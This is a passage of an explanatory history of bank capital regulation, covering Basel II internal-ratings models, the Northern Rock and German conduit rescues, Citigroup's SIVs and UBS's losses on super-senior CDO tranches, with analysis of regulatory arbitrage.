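Under Basel I both mortgages had a weight of 50% and needed $4 of capital. The committee later multiplied IRB results by 1.06 to keep total capital from falling too far, which raises the two weights to about 27% and 17%.

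A bank that honestly estimated a PD of 1% would see its requirement fall by half. The regulators decided on this saving when they set the formula, the correlation and the 99.9% confidence level, which no bank could change. Any further saving depended on the PD and LGD, which the bank supplied. Halving the PD from 1% to 0.5% cuts the requirement by another 38%, and halving the LGD cuts it by 50%.

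Banks' models also had some influence on the part of the formula that regulators controlled. The committee "reverse engineered" the correlations for retail loans from data on past losses that supervisors had collected and from large banks' own internal estimates of how much capital their loans needed.

Banks lose more on each default in a recession, when the houses and other assets securing their loans are worth less, so the formula needs a downturn LGD. The Basel Committee considered setting a standard conversion from average to downturn LGD, as it had for PD, but decided that practice was changing too quickly and left banks to make the adjustment themselves.

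The Basel Committee chose the high confidence level partly as a margin for error in the banks' estimates. That margin applies equally to every bank, so a bank that understates its borrowers' probability of default (PD) still gets a lower capital requirement than an honest competitor. The formula also doesn't account for whether a bank has lent too much to one region or industry, because the capital for each loan depends only on that loan. The committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left the others to supervisory review under Pillar 2.

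A PD is also hard to check because bad years are rare and a loan book produces only one default rate a year, compared with about 250 daily results for a trading model. Under the formula's assumptions, a very large book of mortgages with a true PD of 1% would have a default rate of 0.5% or less in 45 years out of 100. A bank with a few good years of data could honestly report a PD of 0.5%, and a supervisor would struggle to prove it wrong.

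### Warnings from academics

In May 2001 seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, responded to a draft of Basel II in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They agreed that the draft went a long way towards fixing some of Basel I's main defects, and that leaving risk assessment to banks was beneficial in principle. But they thought the package as a whole would make crises more likely, and urged the Basel Committee to "reconsider before it is too late".

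Their main theoretical objection was that banks' models treat risk as something banks' own actions don't affect. In a crisis, banks create risk for one another. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as traders who had made the same bet all tried to get out of it. If a rule makes banks measure risk in similar ways, more of them will try to sell at the same time. The objection applies most clearly to assets that banks can sell quickly. A bank cannot sell its mortgages in two days, though it can stop making new ones.

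The objection that bears most directly on loans is that capital requirements follow estimated default risk, which falls in a boom and rises in a recession. Daníelsson and colleagues expected banks to lend too much when the danger was greatest and too little when the economy needed credit. In the worked example above, a rise in the estimated PD from 0.5% to 1% raises the capital requirement by about 60%, just when a bank would find it hardest to raise money. The rules required banks to use long-run average PDs, which should dampen the swings, but a borrower can still drop to a worse rating grade with a higher average PD.

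They also pointed out that banks had hired teams of well-trained statisticians, and that credit models were far more complex than trading models. They thought supervisors in large rich countries might be able to keep up, but those in poorer countries probably could not.

Feess and Hege wrote that the power to set minimum capital for individual assets was "effectively delegated to the banks themselves". In their model of this arrangement, one bank can invest in a rating system that distinguishes safe projects from risky ones, and it can misreport the results without penalty, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. IRB works well if the bank has plenty of capital or gains little from taking risks. The bank then picks the safe projects and grows, although its competitors are left with worse ones. As the rewards for risk-taking rise, the regulator has to raise the IRB bank's capital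 requirement and may eventually have to set it higher than the standardised one. Feess and Hege concluded that widespread adoption of IRB would not prove it was a good arrangement, since banks might adopt it because it let them take more risk.

Paul Kupiec, one of the two economists behind the precommitment proposal, criticised the formula itself. His paper on the 2001 draft, *The New Basel Capital Accord; The Devil is in the (Calibration) Details*, warned that the proposed numbers could concentrate credit risk in the institutions least able to manage it. By 2006 he was at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. In *Basel II*, Kupiec (2006) argued that the formula would require too little capital even if every bank reported its PDs and LGDs accurately.

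One reason is that the formula takes LGD as fixed, although many studies had found that losses per default rise when defaults do. Companies also tend to draw on their credit lines as they get into trouble, so banks' exposures grow as default becomes more likely. Banks were supposed to allow for both effects in their estimates, but the rules gave them no standard method.

Another reason is that the formula ignores the interest a bank owes on its debt. Kupiec gives the example of a bank that lends $66.14 for a year against an asset that has a 1% chance of being worth less than $59.82 at the end. By the formula's logic, the bank can borrow $59.82, fund the other $6.32 with capital, and have a 1% chance of failing. But with interest, it owes $63.04 at the end of the year, so its true chance of failing is 1.7%. The formula also ignores the interest a bank earns on loans that don't default, which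 reduces the capital it needs. When Kupiec included both kinds of interest, the requirement was still higher than under Basel II.

Defenders could reply that supervisors would fill such gaps through Pillar 2. Kupiec called this untested because Basel II did not ensure that national supervisors would have the necessary powers or use them.

### The US trial run

Before adopting the new rules, US regulators asked banks in late 2004 to calculate what their capital requirements would be under advanced IRB. This was the fourth Quantitative Impact Study, or QIS-4. *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), published jointly by the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators, reports the results for 26 institutions. Their total required capital would have fallen by 15.5%. The median fall was 26%, because several institutions with smaller requirements had larger percentage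 reductions.

The change varied widely by type of loan. Requirements fell by 61.4% for residential mortgages and by 74.3% for home equity credit lines, but rose by 66% for credit cards. Regulators wanted some of this, because Basel I treated a credit card balance like a loan to any private company, and banks lose far more money on cards than on mortgages.

The differences between banks were harder to defend. The regulators asked some of the banks for their estimates on large corporate loans that several of them had made jointly. The banks' capital requirements for the same loan differed significantly, and certain banks' requirements tended to be consistently lower. A similar comparison of mortgages, matched on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value, also found material differences. The regulators concluded that banks' data and methods explained more of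 the variation than the riskiness of their loans did.

QIS-4 was a trial, and the Federal Reserve gives reasons why its results could be too low or too high. No supervisor checked the figures, and many banks were still building their systems. Only a handful had adjusted their LGDs for a downturn, and many had too few years of data, which would make the results too low. But many had not counted collateral and guarantees that would have reduced their requirements, and a few had chosen cautious estimates where data were missing. The economy was also doing well in 2004, and the regulators thought requirements on some types of loan could swing by 20% or more over a business cycle. They could not say whether the finished system would require more or less capital than the trial had shown.

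Even so, FDIC chairman Donald Powell told the Senate Banking Committee in November 2005 that all the agencies had agreed the results were unacceptable. The agencies slowed the US timetable, added safeguards and kept the existing leverage ratio, which does not depend on a bank's estimates.

Other countries got similar results from a later study, QIS-5, and went ahead with Basel II. Kupiec reports that required capital under advanced IRB fell by an average of 7.1% at large international banks and by 26.6% at smaller European ones, mainly because the smaller banks held so many mortgages. Unlike the QIS-4 figures, these include the 1.06 multiplier. Banks' LGD estimates for corporate and similar loans ranged from 10.8% to 67.6%.

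### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British bank, would have benefited more than most banks from the new mortgage weights. In mid-2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, approved Northern Rock's use of its own models under Basel II. Most of its assets were home loans, so the bank expected its required capital to fall substantially.

Almost at once, in July, the bank raised its dividend by 30% and announced plans to buy back shares, while repeating a warning about its funding costs, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*. Dividends and buybacks both reduce capital. On Friday 14 September, long queues formed outside its branches. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published by the House of Commons in January 2008, calls this the first run on a UK bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

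The run on Northern Rock began because the bank lost funding, while its borrowers were still paying their mortgages. It had paid for most of its growth by selling mortgage-backed securities and borrowing from financial institutions rather than by taking deposits. In August 2007 investors worldwide became afraid of mortgage securities, and the bank could no longer raise enough money in those markets. It had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and when depositors heard the news, they went to the branches to withdraw their money. The Treasury Committee blamed the directors above all, for a "reckless business model" that was "excessively reliant on wholesale funding".

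The case is therefore weak evidence that low risk weights cause banks to fail. A bank with twice as much capital might have reassured its lenders, but it would still have needed to replace a lot of borrowing in a market that had closed. The episode is more useful for understanding how a bank behaves when it expects its capital requirement to fall, and for understanding the supervisor that approved its models.

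The Treasury Committee found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that Northern Rock did not endanger the financial system. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that the FSA's own auditors reached a similar view. They found that supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened, that managers had not reviewed the supervisors' work properly, and that too few people were assigned to the job. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel had put the bank on its lightest supervisory regime about 18 months before the run and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three. Property Week, summarising a report in The Times, reported that Northern Rock had broken its capital rules about six months before its collapse without telling its shareholders. If so, the FSA approved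 the bank's models only a few months after the breach.

FSA chief executive Hector Sants accepted that the supervision of Northern Rock had not met an acceptable standard. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008, and that year the bank lost £1.36 billion after £1.15 billion of bad debts, according to Professional Adviser. The bad debts came to about 1.7% of its £67 billion mortgage book. In the worked example, a mortgage with a PD of 0.5% loses 1.35% in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. The comparison is rough, because some of the bad debts may have come from other lending and the bank's own estimates may have differed from those in the example. Still, it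 suggests that a risk weight of around 16% would have left very little room for error. By mid-2009 the bank's capital was below the regulatory minimum, even though the FSA had relaxed the rules for it. The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) gives an estimate that the bank would have needed £4.5 billion to £6 billion of additional capital in 2008 to continue in its original form.

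### Adoption dates and the 2008 crisis

Banks could start using foundation IRB at the end of 2006 and advanced IRB at the end of 2007. The Basel Committee limited the initial savings with temporary floors based on Basel I. A bank on IRB had to hold at least 95% of its Basel I requirement in the first year, 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009. A bank whose only asset was a $100 mortgage with an IRB requirement of $1.25 would still have needed $3.60 of capital in 2008.

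The United States implemented Basel II later. The FDIC (2005) explained that the United States planned to allow only the advanced approach, and only at the largest and most complex banks. The rule was still a proposal in September 2006, and the first US banks began using their models for official capital ratios in 2014.

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, argued in a briefing paper that IRB models could not have been to blame for the failures of the crisis because most banks only began using them in 2008. This is largely right for commercial banks, which made the bad mortgage loans and bought the bad mortgage securities of 2004 to 2007 almost entirely under Basel I. Those in the United States had no IRB models in force. The large US investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were an exception. From 2004–05 their regulator, the Securities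 and Exchange Commission, had them calculate group capital by a method consistent with Basel II, using their own models for credit risk as well as trading risk.

Even if the argument is right, internal models could have contributed to the crisis, since banks had already been using them for trading risk for about a decade. Basel II could also have had effects before its start date. It was final in 2004, and a bank could plan its growth and dividends around a lower capital requirement, as Northern Rock seems to have done. Nobody has shown that such planning was widespread enough to matter for the crisis as a whole.

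Basel II may also have taken up attention that regulators needed elsewhere. Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, suggests that adopting it may have distracted from more fundamental principles when the real shortage was of liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash). The Treasury Committee, in *Banking Crisis*, a later report on regulation, also thought that the Basel rules had arguably made things worse by distracting leading experts. This criticism is plausible, but it is about the complexity of the rules and would apply even if every bank's estimates had been perfect.

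The dates do not show whether the estimates were accurate. A model that a bank had not yet used could not have caused a crisis, but it could still have been wrong. As evidence on accuracy, the Institute of International Finance pointed out that average risk weights at major banks had risen since they adopted IRB, and took this as a sign of greater caution. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, agreed that banks generally know their balance sheets better than regulators do. But it replied that an average can hide large differences between banks, and that a rise means little without some way to tell what the right level would be. A simpler explanation for the rise is that banks adopted IRB just as a deep recession began. Under IRB, a recession raises estimated default rates, and therefore risk weights, whether or not banks have become more careful.

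## Off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2008

Even without internal models, banks could hold very little capital against mortgage securities. Under Basel I, a bank could have a separate company buy the securities, and the bank often needed no capital for its promise to support that company. By July 2007 such companies had $1.3 trillion of short-term debt outstanding, more than the US government had in Treasury bills. Commercial banks ran about three quarters of the market.

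### How a conduit works

Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. An asset-backed commercial paper conduit is a company that sells commercial paper backed by a pool of loans or securities. *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010) describes Ormond Quay, a conduit that the state-owned German bank Sachsen LB set up in 2004.

1. The bank, called the sponsor, sets up a company with almost no capital. Ormond Quay's equity was about $36 million, or 0.3% of its assets.
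2. The company buys assets that take years to pay off. Ormond Quay bought AAA-rated securities, more than half of them backed by home loans.
3. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, usually with a maturity of 30 days or less. The main buyers are money market funds, which want safe assets that they can quickly turn into cash.
4. When the paper matures, the company sells new paper to repay the old. If nobody will buy it, the bank supplies the cash.
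5. The bank keeps what is left of the income from the assets after paying interest on the paper, or charges a fee for its promise.

The company borrows short-term and lends long-term, as a bank does, but with far less capital. Investors accepted this because of the bank's promise to back it. Moody's gave Ormond Quay's paper its top short-term rating because Sachsen LB backed it, and Moody's considered Sachsen LB's promise good enough because the bank still had an old state guarantee.

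Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, distinguish four kinds of promise, including credit guarantees, liquidity guarantees and extendible notes. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repays maturing paper whatever the assets are worth. Under a liquidity guarantee, it repays only if the assets are not in default. Extendible notes are similar to liquidity guarantees, but the conduit can delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gives the assets more time to default first.

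The fourth kind is the arrangement in a structured investment vehicle (SIV). A SIV sells some commercial paper with bank support and longer-term notes with no guarantee. In July 2007 SIVs had about $400 billion of these notes outstanding.

A liquidity guarantee is meant to protect investors if the market stops working. GlobalCapital's *Fire brigade called to IKB but losses hidden in smoke* explains that such guarantees are "not intended to cover the credit risk of the assets", so investors are supposed to bear the losses if the loans go bad. But the contracts usually counted an asset as in default only after a rating agency had cut it below investment grade, or after late payments had passed a set level. Both take time, while half of the paper outstanding had a maturity of 28 days or less. Investors who saw trouble coming could refuse to renew their paper and collect the bank's cash before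 the assets officially defaulted, which left the bank with the assets and their losses.

### The capital saving

To calculate capital for a guarantee, regulators first multiply it by a conversion factor, which turns it into an equivalent amount of lending:

capital = amount guaranteed × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%.

US regulators assumed a short-term liquidity guarantee carried no credit risk, so they gave it a factor of zero. Most European regulators did the same. The table shows the capital a bank needed for $10 billion of loans with a 100% risk weight.

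| Where the loans are | Conversion factor | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | None | $800 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $800 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | 50% | $400 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the 2004 US rule | 0% | $0 |
| The same, under the 2004 US rule | 10% | $80 million |

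Real conduits saved slightly less capital because sponsors typically added a credit guarantee on 5–10% of the assets, which would require another $40 million to $80 million of capital in this example.

The saving nearly disappeared after Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, decided that banks should consolidate their conduits, meaning report the conduits' assets and debts as their own. This would have raised the requirement for the $10 billion conduit back to $800 million.

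The bank regulators prevented this in July 2004 by letting banks leave consolidated conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets. In return, they set the 10% factor for guarantees of a year or less. The rule treats a line as a credit guarantee if it fails certain asset-quality tests (Federal Reserve, 2004). Regulators had first proposed 20%, while the industry pushed for 7%, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*.

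US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which would have counted the consolidated assets in full. They avoided this by selling expected loss notes, which transferred a conduit's expected loss to an outside investor and allowed the bank to keep the conduit off its balance sheet. Past default rates were so low that these notes came to about 0.1% of a conduit's assets. On $10 billion of assets, the investor would take the first $10 million of losses. If the assets lost 10% of their value, the bank could lose the other $990 million. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank restructured two large conduits and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

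Commercial paper from conduits stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004. Between September 2004 and July 2007, commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion to $900 billion. The new US rule had raised the charge from zero to 10%, but it ended the threat of a much larger increase. The boom in US mortgage lending probably contributed too, but it cannot easily explain why mortgage lenders and other sponsors outside commercial banking, which had less to gain from the capital rules, did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

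### Did banks do it to save capital?

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, almost the whole market. At the start of 2007 there were 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it and credit guarantees only 13%. Both types of guarantee exposed a sponsor to nearly the same risk, but a credit guarantee required full capital. Commercial banks seldom used credit guarantees, which were more common among firms subject to other capital rules. This pattern is good evidence of regulatory arbitrage, since banks chose the type of guarantee that required less capital.

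Conduits also earned banks very little. Deutsche Bank reported €6 million of fees on a commitment of €6.3 billion, and Bank of New York Mellon reported a similar rate, about 0.1% of assets. Under a full capital requirement, a bank would have had to hold $800 million of equity against a $10 billion conduit. If equity costs five percentage points a year more than short-term debt, that would have added $40 million a year in funding costs. The conduit would have earned about $10 million in fees, so the bank would have lost $30 million a year on it.

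This calculation depends on the 100% risk weight, but US rules already gave the highest-rated securitised debt a weight of 20%. At that weight the extra cost is $8 million, and the conduit makes a small profit even with full capital. The calculation is therefore more convincing for conduits that held ordinary loans than for American conduits that held mostly AAA securities.

The researchers also tested whether banks with less capital used conduits more, using data on 126 large US and European banks from 2000 to 2006. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, its paper with liquidity guarantees was higher by 10.4% of its equity. The average amount of such paper was 25.2% of equity. They found only a weak relationship with the official risk-based ratio, which they had expected because conduits keep that ratio looking healthy.

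This test is weaker than it looks, because equity is part of both measures. If a bank's equity falls while its conduits stay the same size, its ratio of equity to assets falls and its conduit paper rises as a share of equity. At the sample averages, this arithmetic alone would produce an effect of about 12%. Paper with credit guarantees showed no clear relationship, but banks had so little of it (1.8% of equity on average) that the test could not have detected a proportionate effect. The choice of guarantee is stronger evidence for arbitrage.

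Sponsors could also point out that many conduits financed ordinary business assets, such as unpaid customer invoices, for which 8% may have been too much capital. A sponsor that keeps the risk also has a reason to choose assets carefully. Conduits that held such receivables kept more of their funding in the crisis than other conduits, but the other conduits received almost equally generous capital treatment.

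### IKB and Sachsen LB

IKB, a medium-sized German bank that lent to industrial companies, had promised about €8.1 billion in off-balance-sheet liquidity lines to a conduit called Rhineland Funding. Its portfolio investment business, which included Rhineland, made an operating profit of €11.3 million in 2006–07, or 0.06% of its €18.3 billion of investments, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 2008 on State aid measure C 10/08* (2008).

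On 20 July 2007 IKB told investors that "the bulk of our investments are in portfolios of corporate loans", as American Banker's *AT A GLANCE* (2007) later reported. A week later another German bank cut off IKB's credit. The German bank supervisor, BaFin, announced that it would close IKB unless others took over the risks of the Rhineland lines. Over the weekend KfW, a state-owned development bank and IKB's largest shareholder, agreed to take over those risks with help from Germany's banking associations.

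IKB (2007) announced on 30 July that there had been "few loan defaults" so far. IKB was in danger because investors might stop buying Rhineland's paper, which could happen long before borrowers stopped paying. The losses came later, and the worst-case estimate for the off-balance-sheet assets grew from an initial €2.5 billion to €7 billion by autumn 2008. The Yale New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections* puts the German government's loss on the rescue at more than €9 billion.

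The fear spread on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their US mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate. By December, the amount of paper outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

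Sachsen LB was in an even worse position than IKB. It had €880 million of capital, but Ormond Quay needed up to €17.1 billion of cash, more than 19 times as much. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 June 2008 on State aid C 9/08* (2008) found that Sachsen LB could not supply the credit it had promised, and that selling the assets in a hurry would have made it insolvent. At a 100% risk weight, an 8% capital requirement on €17.1 billion would have been nearly €1.4 billion, which is more than Sachsen LB had, so it could not have promised that much credit if it had needed full capital for the promise.

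On 19 August a group of other public-sector banks agreed to buy whatever paper Ormond Quay could not sell. A week later LBBW, a larger state-owned bank, agreed to buy Sachsen LB. The assets kept losing value, and in December LBBW insisted on protection. The state of Saxony guaranteed €2.75 billion of losses, a fifth of its annual budget according to DW's *EU Approves State Bailout of Germany's SachsenLB Bank* (2008). As part of the deal, the banks moved €17.5 billion of the investments into a new off-balance-sheet vehicle. LBBW provided just under half of the funding to avoid having to consolidate the vehicle.

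### Citigroup's SIVs

Citigroup managed seven SIVs with $87 billion of assets in August 2007. InvestmentNews' *Citigroup provides $7.6 billion to SIVs* reported that autumn that the bank held no equity in them. Citigroup had agreed to buy up to $10 billion of their commercial paper, but most of their debt was notes it had not guaranteed. When investors stopped buying new debt, the SIVs sold assets to repay existing debt, and by December their assets had fallen to $49 billion.

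Citigroup had insisted that it would not consolidate the structured investment vehicles (SIVs) it advised, according to Accountancy Age's *Citi brings $49bn SIVs on balance sheet*. It reversed that position on 13 December 2007, while two rating agencies were considering downgrades of the SIVs' senior debt. *Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs* (2007) announced that the bank would support the debt and take the vehicles onto its balance sheet. Citigroup said that 97% of the assets had one of the two highest ratings and that holders of $2.5 billion of junior notes would take the first losses. It expected to provide little or no money and estimated that its main capital ratio would fall by about 0.16 percentage points.

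*Citi bails out struggling SIVs* (2007) reports that Moody's then downgraded Citigroup. That month the bank also consolidated about $25 billion of assets from conduits that funded bundles of other debts. It had given liquidity guarantees in that case, and Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008) describes the consolidation as an alternative to using them.

Citigroup's decision to support its SIVs is harder to cover with a capital rule than the German cases. IKB and Sachsen LB had signed contracts, so a regulator could have required capital against those commitments in advance. Citigroup chose to do much more than its contracts required, presumably because letting the SIVs fail would have damaged its reputation with investors.

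### Who lost money

Acharya and colleagues took the commercial paper that investors held in July 2007 and tracked it until the end of 2008. They counted a conduit as in default unless they found a statement that it had repaid its investors.

| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
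| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |
| All | $1,396 billion | 2.5% |

Investors with a liquidity guarantee did exactly as well as those with a credit guarantee. If liquidity guarantees had left credit risk with investors, as regulators assumed, some of those investors should have lost money.

If conduit assets lost 5–15% of their value, sponsors lost $68–204 billion, while investors in the conduits' commercial paper lost about $2–5 billion. The totals are rough because few banks published their losses. State Street, one that did, appears to have lost about 23%. The split between sponsors and investors is more reliable, although it excludes the SIVs' unguaranteed notes. Taxpayers also bore some of the sponsors' losses. IKB's and Sachsen LB's investors got their money back because others rescued the banks.

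Share prices fell in the same pattern. Citigroup's conduits had about as much paper outstanding as the bank had capital, while Wells Fargo had no conduits. Over the three days around 9 August, a difference of that size was associated with a share return 1.1 percentage points lower, after allowing for other differences between banks. The researchers found no such relationship in any month from January to July, so the August gap probably reflects the conduits rather than a lasting weakness of the banks that ran them.

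### Spain and Portugal

Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks in those two countries sponsored no conduits. German banks sponsored $204 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007.

The contrast fits the arbitrage explanation but is weak evidence on its own. Italian, Danish and Swedish banks each sponsored less than $2 billion, although Acharya and colleagues name only Spain and Portugal as exceptions to Europe's lenient treatment. Lenient rules were evidently not enough to make banks set up conduits. Large banks were more likely to sponsor them, and national banking systems differ in many other ways. Supervisors who closed this loophole may also have been strict in other ways that discouraged conduits.

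Acharya and Schnabl call the role of regulation a conjecture based on descriptive evidence. Clara Vega, a Federal Reserve economist who discussed their paper, recommended a "horse race" between capital requirements, government guarantees and conflicts of interest inside banks. Two strict countries are too few for that comparison. A better test would follow banks in one country before and after a change in its rule. The US experience of 2001 to 2004 comes closest, and it also suggests that regulation mattered. Spain and Portugal can show at most that a full capital charge may be enough to keep banks out of this business.

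Spain treated conduits strictly, but many of its savings banks later failed because of property loans on their own balance sheets.

### Other reasons for conduits

Conduits gave banks cheap funding. Money market funds bought the conduits' commercial paper at interest rates close to the Federal Reserve's target rate. Three quarters of the paper was in dollars, which European banks could not easily raise from depositors at home. The European Commission adds that vehicles like Ormond Quay could fund themselves more cheaply than banks partly because banks had to meet liquidity requirements.

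The funding was so cheap because investors wanted safe short-term assets. Some economists trace this demand to a "savings glut" in Asia and parts of Europe, where countries with trade surpluses wanted safe dollar investments. Vega thought this might still have been the main cause of the crisis. Acharya and Schnabl replied that the amount of conduit paper in a country was unrelated to whether the country had a trade surplus or deficit. Their evidence counts against a simple version of the theory, but money from surplus countries could still have made the paper easier to sell, wherever the sponsor was.

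The capital rule, rather than cheap funding or investor demand, explains why banks preferred liquidity guarantees to credit guarantees. Investors would have been at least as happy with a credit guarantee.

Banks may also have wanted to make their balance sheets look smaller, but this cannot have been their only reason for using conduits. When European banks adopted international accounting standards in the early 2000s, they had to consolidate their conduits in their published accounts. They kept using conduits, which most regulators still ignored when calculating required capital. This motive is harder to separate from the capital motive in the United States, where the accounting treatment also affected capital requirements through the leverage ratio.

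### Later repairs

Under Basel II's standardised approach, the conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees was 20%. The Basel Committee raised it to 50% in 2009 as part of Basel 2.5. This increased the capital requirement for the $10 billion conduit, at a 100% risk weight, from $160 million to $400 million.

In June 2009 the US accounting board issued a standard that stopped banks from using expected loss notes to keep vehicles off their balance sheets. Under the standard, a company must consolidate a vehicle if it controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. The test depends on control rather than legal ownership, much as a safety rule for AI could cover systems that a developer uses only internally. In January 2010 US bank regulators withdrew the exemption they had granted in 2004, allowing up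 to a year for the transition. A US bank that had to consolidate its conduit then had to hold capital against the conduit's assets as if it had bought them itself.

These changes dealt with written guarantees and control. Voluntary rescues like Citigroup's are harder to regulate because there may be no contract to measure. In 2017 the Basel Committee issued guidelines on "step-in risk", the risk that a bank will support a company it has no obligation to support. The bank itself assesses which companies it might support and reports the result to its supervisor. The guidelines set no automatic capital charge.

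## Choosing assets for their low risk weights

A bank that keeps its assets on its balance sheet can still take more risk without raising its RWA, by choosing the riskiest assets that qualify for each risk weight. David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who had worked on the review by Jackson and colleagues, called this "cherry-picking" in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000).

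Jones was more concerned with newer techniques, which used securitisation to concentrate a portfolio's risk in pieces that needed less capital in total. He thought arbitrage would continue as long as risk weights differed widely from actual risk.

### Tranches and ratings

A securitisation usually divides the claims on a pool of loans into layers called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $1 billion pool of mortgages has a bottom tranche of $40 million, a middle tranche of $60 million and a top tranche of $900 million. The bottom tranche takes the first $40 million of losses and the middle tranche takes the next $60 million. The top tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than 10%. If a rating agency considers that very unlikely, it can rate the top tranche AAA even if many of the borrowers are risky.

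From 2002, US rules tied the risk weight of securitised debt to these ratings: 20% for AAA or AA, 50% for A, 100% for BBB and 200% for BB. The table compares three ways to invest $1 billion, assuming that each earns $2 million a year more than it costs to fund.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed | Yearly return on that capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA corporate bonds | 100% | $80 million | 2.5% |
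| US mortgages | 50% | $40 million | 5% |
| AAA securities backed by such mortgages | 20% | $16 million | 12.5% |

A bank that sold its mortgages and bought AAA securities backed by similar ones therefore cut its capital requirement by 60%. Some of that cut was justified, because other investors would take the first losses. But the risk weight was the same for every AAA security, and investors did not consider them all equally safe. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, cite research showing that these tranches paid higher yields than other securities with similar capital requirements.

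The rating was least informative for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which were securitisations of other securitisations. Suppose a CDO buys the middle tranche of 100 pools like the one above and issues its own tranches, most rated AAA. The CDO loses nothing if every pool loses 4%, but if every pool loses 10%, all the middle tranches are worthless, and so is every tranche of the CDO. The AAA rating depended on the assumption that mortgages across the United States would not default at the same time.

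### UBS

In 2007 and the first half of 2008, UBS, the largest Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion on securities linked to US mortgages and other US debt. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) attributes $21.7 billion of this to "super-senior" tranches of CDOs, which ranked above the other AAA tranches. UBS held $50 billion of these tranches just before the crisis.

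Part of this holding came from UBS's CDO desk, which created CDOs and sold them to investors. Few investors wanted the super-senior tranches because their yields were so low, so the desk kept them. UBS also bought $20.8 billion of its super-senior tranches from other firms, according to its 2008 report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

The desk could make money on such low yields because UBS lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with the money. The desk borrowed at low rates because of the bank's high credit rating, bought tranches that paid slightly more, and recorded the difference as income. Because the margin was small, the desk had to hold large positions.

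For the biggest group of positions, the desk bought protection against losses of only about 2–4% of face value. Its analysis of past price movements indicated that this would be enough, so it treated the positions as fully hedged. On a $1 billion position, the protection would cover the first $20–40 million of losses. UBS wrote down about 43% of the $50 billion it had held in super-senior tranches. A $1 billion position that fell by that much would have cost the bank around $400 million after the hedge paid out.

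The hedged positions looked nearly riskless in UBS's risk system. The bank treated them as neutral for VaR and left them out of key internal risk reports. Most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the positions needed little regulatory capital because of their ratings, in line with international practice. A full 8% capital charge would have come to $4 billion. That would not have covered the losses, but would have made a very small margin much less attractive.

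UBS's management was cautious about some kinds of risk. It repeatedly refused requests to take more risk in lending to heavily indebted companies, and after losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s it preferred securities that it expected to be able to sell. But it had also set its investment bank ambitious profit targets. Assets that used hardly any of the risk limit were therefore an obvious way to grow, for the same reason that low risk weights attract a bank short of capital.

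The commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for their bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It relied partly on the bank's own inquiry, which UBS's general counsel and internal auditors had prepared with help from outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. But the desk's behaviour supports the finding. The staff seem to have believed their own measurements, because the desk added more super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, when a trader who understood the risk would probably have been selling.

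UBS had some reasons for doubt. Internal auditors had told a risk committee that losses could suddenly exhaust a CDO's lower tranches, and the commission found no sign that anyone followed this up. The bank had rejected harsher assumptions for its stress tests as unrealistic. Its research analysts published warnings about subprime mortgages, though even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. The commission concluded that UBS had violated its legal duty of proper business conduct. The bank lost 20.9 billion Swiss francs in 2008, and the Swiss National Bank set up a fund to take up to $39.1 billion of its bad assets, according to Risk.net's *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

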